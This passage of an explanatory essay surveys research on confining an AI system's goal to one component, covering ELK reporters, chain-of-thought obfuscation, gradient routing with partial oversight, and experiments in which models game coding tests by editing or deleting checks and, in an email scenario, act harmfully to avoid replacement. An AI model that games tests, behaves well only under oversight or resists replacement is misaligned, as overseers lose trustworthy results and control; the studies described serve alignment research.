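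For example, suppose going left leads to a coin half the time and an empty room otherwise, and the agent's choices show that going left is worth 1 on average. The agent could value the coin at 2 and the room at 0, the coin at 0 and the room at 2, or even the coin at −9 and the room at 11. Now suppose that in a new building, going left leads to the coin 90% of the time. Going left is then worth 1.8, 0.2 or −7 respectively, although agents with any of these values would have behaved identically before.

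Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. They consider actions whose outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment than in the old one. For any average rewards assigned to those actions, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives exactly those averages in the new environment. The theorem needs rewards that can depend on an action's outcome, but this ambiguity disappears if they depend only on the state and the action.

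Better data can also reduce ambiguity about the reward. Suppose people compare short stretches of behaviour, including single steps, and make mistakes more often when two options are close in value. If the developers know exactly how the error rate depends on the gap in value, unlimited comparisons determine the reward for every transition possible in that environment. Perfect judges would reveal less, because their answers give only the order of the options. In the example, someone could compare "left, then coin" with "left, then empty room", a choice the agent never gets to make. Developers who want to freeze a reward component therefore have good reason to train it on comparisons of outcomes as well as demonstrations. But such data doesn't constrain the reward for transitions that were impossible during training.

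### A frozen predictor and two possible reporters

A component's objective can be undetermined even when its job is known. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and plans actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some plans might involve tampering with the cameras. The predictor could then represent that something has gone wrong even though the predicted video looks fine.

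Developers might therefore add a reporter, which takes the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. Suppose they freeze the predictor and train the reporter on cases where people can see what happened. Let $z$ be the predictor's state, $v(z)$ the video it predicts, and $q$ a question. Two reporters fit the training data:

$$r_{\text{direct}}(z, q) = \text{what } z \text{ implies about } q, \qquad r_{\text{human}}(z, q) = \text{what a person would conclude from } v(z).$$

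The first is called the direct translator and the second the human simulator. In every training case the person is right, so the two give the same answers and have the same loss. They differ if a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, because the human simulator then reports that the diamond is safe.

*Prizes for ELK proposals* explains the difference by modeling the predictor and the person as two Bayes nets, networks of variables linked by probabilities. The direct translator maps the predictor's variables onto the person's, including those no camera shows. The human simulator translates only the observations, then infers the rest as the person would.

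Freezing works as intended in this case. The reporter can't corrupt the predictor, and no other component answers questions. But the developers don't know whether they have trained the reporter to give the truth or what people would believe. More labels of the same kind won't settle this, because the two objectives lead to different answers only in cases people get wrong.

One proposed remedy is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state, because a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same, while a direct translator's answers also depend on what the cameras miss. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible given the video. Its answers could vary by any amount and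 still reflect only what the person could infer.

Another reply is that simulating a person should take a lot of computation, whereas the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has done. A penalty on the reporter's size or computation would then favour the direct translator. This might well work if the predictor's concepts resemble human ones. If its concepts are very different, translating them could be harder than imitating a person's fairly simple reasoning, and the same penalty would favour the human simulator.

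A third idea is to penalise the reporter for containing information about what people believe. But people believe the truth in the training cases, so a penalty measured there would also discourage true answers. To avoid this, developers would need cases where belief and truth differ, which brings back the original problem.

These counterexamples describe reporters that training might produce, but they don't show that training usually produces them. The Alignment Research Center was looking for methods that work in the worst case. A guarantee has to meet that standard, but a developer who is satisfied with a strong tendency could reasonably test some of these penalties.

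### How reward on one part shapes another

Even a correct reward can affect components it wasn't meant for. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025) studies language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers may want to penalise bad answers without influencing the reasoning, so that it remains an accurate record. The paper identifies two ways that training on answers influences the reasoning anyway. First, the same weights produce the reasoning and the answers, so a habit learned for answers can carry over to the reasoning. Second, the answer depends on the reasoning, so training also reinforces the reasoning that preceded a rewarded answer.

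Separate components remove only the first route. Suppose weights $\theta$ produce the reasoning $c$ and separate weights $\phi$ produce the answer $o$ from it. If reward depends only on the answer, reinforcement learning still gives the reasoning component the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R(o)] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(o)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c)\big],$$

which usually isn't zero. If harmless-looking reasoning tends to precede rewarded answers, $\theta$ learns to produce it. A stop-gradient between the components doesn't prevent this, because the credit arrives through the reward and not through the backward pass from one component to the other. Freezing $\theta$ does prevent it, at the price of reasoning that can't improve.

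In *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) study the same two routes in agents that choose from a fixed list of actions. They prove that training can change the mechanism behind one decision independently of the others only if the mechanisms start out independent, which rules out shared weights, and their training signals are also independent.

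All policy-gradient methods fail this test because the action probabilities must add up to 1, so the update for each depends on the others. Methods that add up rewards over several steps also fail, since every step shares the same total. Methods that learn from one step at a time can pass if each action has its own network and the sequence of states contains no cycles.

The experiments used tiny tasks. In one, an agent had learned three decisions in a row and then had to change only the last. A method that passed the test learned the change 13.9 times more efficiently than PPO, a standard policy-gradient method. Giving PPO a separate network for each action helped, but it still seemed to unlearn the first two decisions, which had been correct, and then relearn them. In another experiment, where the agent returned to an earlier task, separate networks alone were enough. Which route matters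 more therefore depends on the task. Chang and colleagues note that the independence holds only within a single update. Over many updates, the components adapt to one another.

### Diamond and Ghost

Cloud and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on putting two goals in two components. An agent moves on a five-by-five grid, where two of the squares end the episode. The developers want it to reach the one called Diamond and avoid the one called Ghost. At the start of each episode, each of these two squares is independently placed under oversight with some probability. If the agent ends on a square without oversight, the training signal shows only that it reached one of the two. The agent can see which squares are under oversight, so it could learn to behave well only where there is oversight.

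The network has two experts and a gate that sets how much each contributes to the choice of move. Reaching a Diamond or a Ghost square earns a reward of 1. If the agent reaches a Diamond under oversight, gradient routing lets only the Diamond expert learn from the episode, and the gate learns to favour that expert. The same method trains the Ghost expert when the agent reaches a Ghost under oversight. Episodes without oversight update the whole network. After training, the researchers set the gate so that only the Diamond expert is active.

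This method was compared with two ordinary ones. Naive training gave a reward of −1 if an episode ended at Ghost under oversight and 1 for any other ending. The agent learned the behavior this reward encourages: it avoided Ghost under oversight and otherwise went to it if it was closer. The other method trained only on episodes with a known ending, and below 40% oversight it never learned to take the shortest path to Diamond.

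Gradient routing did better than the other methods when oversight was low. It reached useful performance with only 1% oversight, and with 5% it performed as well as the other methods did with about 30%. With 10%, it learned three to four times faster than a baseline that was given the ending of every episode it trained on, although that baseline eventually scored higher.

Its final score was lower because, with the Ghost expert off, the agent almost never headed for Ghost but still walked into Ghost if Ghost lay on the shortest path to Diamond. The deletion had removed its tendency to seek Ghost. The developers also wanted it to avoid Ghost, but no component had learned that preference, and removing a component can't add it.

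Neither routing nor the learned gate reliably made the experts specialise on its own. With routing alone, they specialised a little at first and then, on average, stopped.

Both experts also received the whole grid, so each could learn to navigate it independently. The experiment separated two tendencies partly by letting each component have its own copy of this skill. Duplicating the skill takes few resources on a grid with 25 squares, but duplicating a language model's general ability would take a lot.

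Cloud and colleagues discuss this trade-off using their distinction between capabilities and dispositions. They expect dispositions to be easier to separate during training, because several dispositions can share one set of capabilities within a network. But after a component is deleted, the remaining ones may have to act in situations that it used to handle and that they were not trained to handle well. Developers can normally repair such damage with more training, but this could also change the disposition they were trying to keep.

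### Reward hacking in a removable adapter

Ward and colleagues applied the idea to language models with up to 32 billion weights. They targeted reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward in a way its developers didn't intend. They added two adapters to a frozen model. If a monitor flagged an attempt as a hack, only the second adapter learned from it. Otherwise, both learned. The monitor never changed the reward. After training, the researchers deleted the second adapter.

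In the main experiment, a model with 8 billion weights had to combine given numbers to reach a target. It also returned the code that tested its answer, so it could cheat by editing the test. The monitor detected only one kind of cheating, replacing the test with one that always passes. When Ward and colleagues penalised that, the model stopped doing it but learned to delete the check on which numbers it had used, which it did in about 26% of attempts. The naive agent in the gridworld had likewise learned to go to Ghost where nobody was checking.

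With routing, the model used the detectable hack in up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were active. After the second adapter was deleted, it hacked in 1.6% of attempts, compared with 4.7% before this training, and the share of problems it solved honestly was about 16 percentage points higher. Without routing, when both adapters learned from everything, deleting one left the model hacking in about 22% of attempts.

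This experiment doesn't show that the second adapter captured every kind of cheating. The undetectable hacks never appeared during training, probably because the detectable one already earned the full reward. Six toy environments provide better evidence. In some of them, the model kept using undetectable hacks throughout training, and deleting the adapter still suppressed them.

The adapter may have acquired something like a goal of passing tests by any means, or just a trick. Ward and colleagues tried the model on other programming problems in a similar format. With both adapters active, it hacked 39.6% of the time, mostly by writing the expected answers directly into its solution, compared with 11.5% for the original model. That hack hadn't been possible in the training task, so the adapter had learned something broader than one trick. Deleting the adapter reduced the rate to 9.9%. But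 in four of five formats that differed more from training, the adapter hardly affected the rate of hacking. A general goal should have increased hacking in more of those formats.

The 32-billion-weight model learned from recorded attempts at programming tasks, some of which contained hacks. When the researchers explicitly told it to cheat, the routed model never did, compared with about 30% of the time for the untrained model and 80% for a version trained without routing. This is a striking result from one training run per method and 99 test tasks. (As Ward and colleagues point out, a model that won't cheat when told to isn't following instructions, which developers may not want.)

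The method fails if the model always hacks. In one version of a sorting task, the model tried the hack on every problem, including those where it couldn't work, so the model never produced a correctly sorted list for the first adapter to learn from.

### Identical fine-tuning, different values

Gradient routing is meant to control which part of a model learns a disposition. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, May 2026) shows that an earlier stage of training can determine which values a model learns from a later one. The researchers added a stage between a language model's initial training and its fine-tuning, in which the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss its specification, the text in which developers describe how it should behave and why.

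In their simplest test, they wrote two specifications that recommended the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One justified these preferences by the value of affordable things and the other by attachment to American culture. They trained two copies of a model with 8 billion weights, each on documents about one of the specifications, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability specification then preferred affordable art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on political questions. The fine-tuning conversations covered none of these subjects.

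The coin-toss argument about freezing applies in reverse here. Both copies had the same final stage, so that stage can't explain why their values differ. The difference came from the first stage, so it would be wrong to assume that the first stage taught only knowledge and the second taught the values. The first-stage documents discussed the values explicitly, so it isn't surprising that they had some effect. But copies trained only on the documents and then on general instruction data showed the intended values less strongly than copies that had both stages, so the result depended on the combination.

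A more realistic test put models in charge of a company's email, where they learned that they might be replaced and could do something harmful to prevent it. With both stages, the rate of harmful behaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one model with 32 billion weights and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning on examples with written-out reasoning, without the earlier stage, lowered the rates to 48% and 14%. In the second model, much more fine-tuning of this kind nearly closed the gap, so the earlier stage may matter most when fine-tuning data are limited.

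Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that choosing between explanations of behaviour requires assumptions that can't be derived from the behaviour itself. In these experiments, the documents provided something like those assumptions, because they gave the model a reason for the preferences it was about to learn. This is useful for alignment, but it complicates staged training because a world model trained on ordinary text will also have absorbed many reasons for acting, which could affect what a separate goal component later learns from its own data.

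### Whether a goal has a location

Some readers will object that a goal may not be in any single component. If a planner learns to seek low scores instead of high ones, it reverses a frozen goal. The goal therefore seems to belong to the components together, just as the agent's choice of left depended on both its reward and its planner.

This is a good objection to the idea that developers could extract a goal, freeze it and rely on it in any system. It is less damaging to objective confinement, which can hold even if the goal isn't stored in one place. Confinement requires the system's goal to change when developers change the intended component, and to stay the same when the other components change in ways that later training might cause. A small component is unlikely to meet this standard under every possible change to the rest of the system, so a guarantee would have to specify which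 changes it covers.

The Diamond and Ghost experiment comes closest to meeting the first half of this requirement, since switching experts changes where the agent goes. But each expert contains most of what the agent needs to act, including the ability to navigate. Confining a goal to a component gets easier as that component makes up more of the agent, and it is trivial when the component is the whole agent. A small goal component attached to a large shared model would be much more useful to developers, but in that design the rest of the system has far more influence over what the component's output means.
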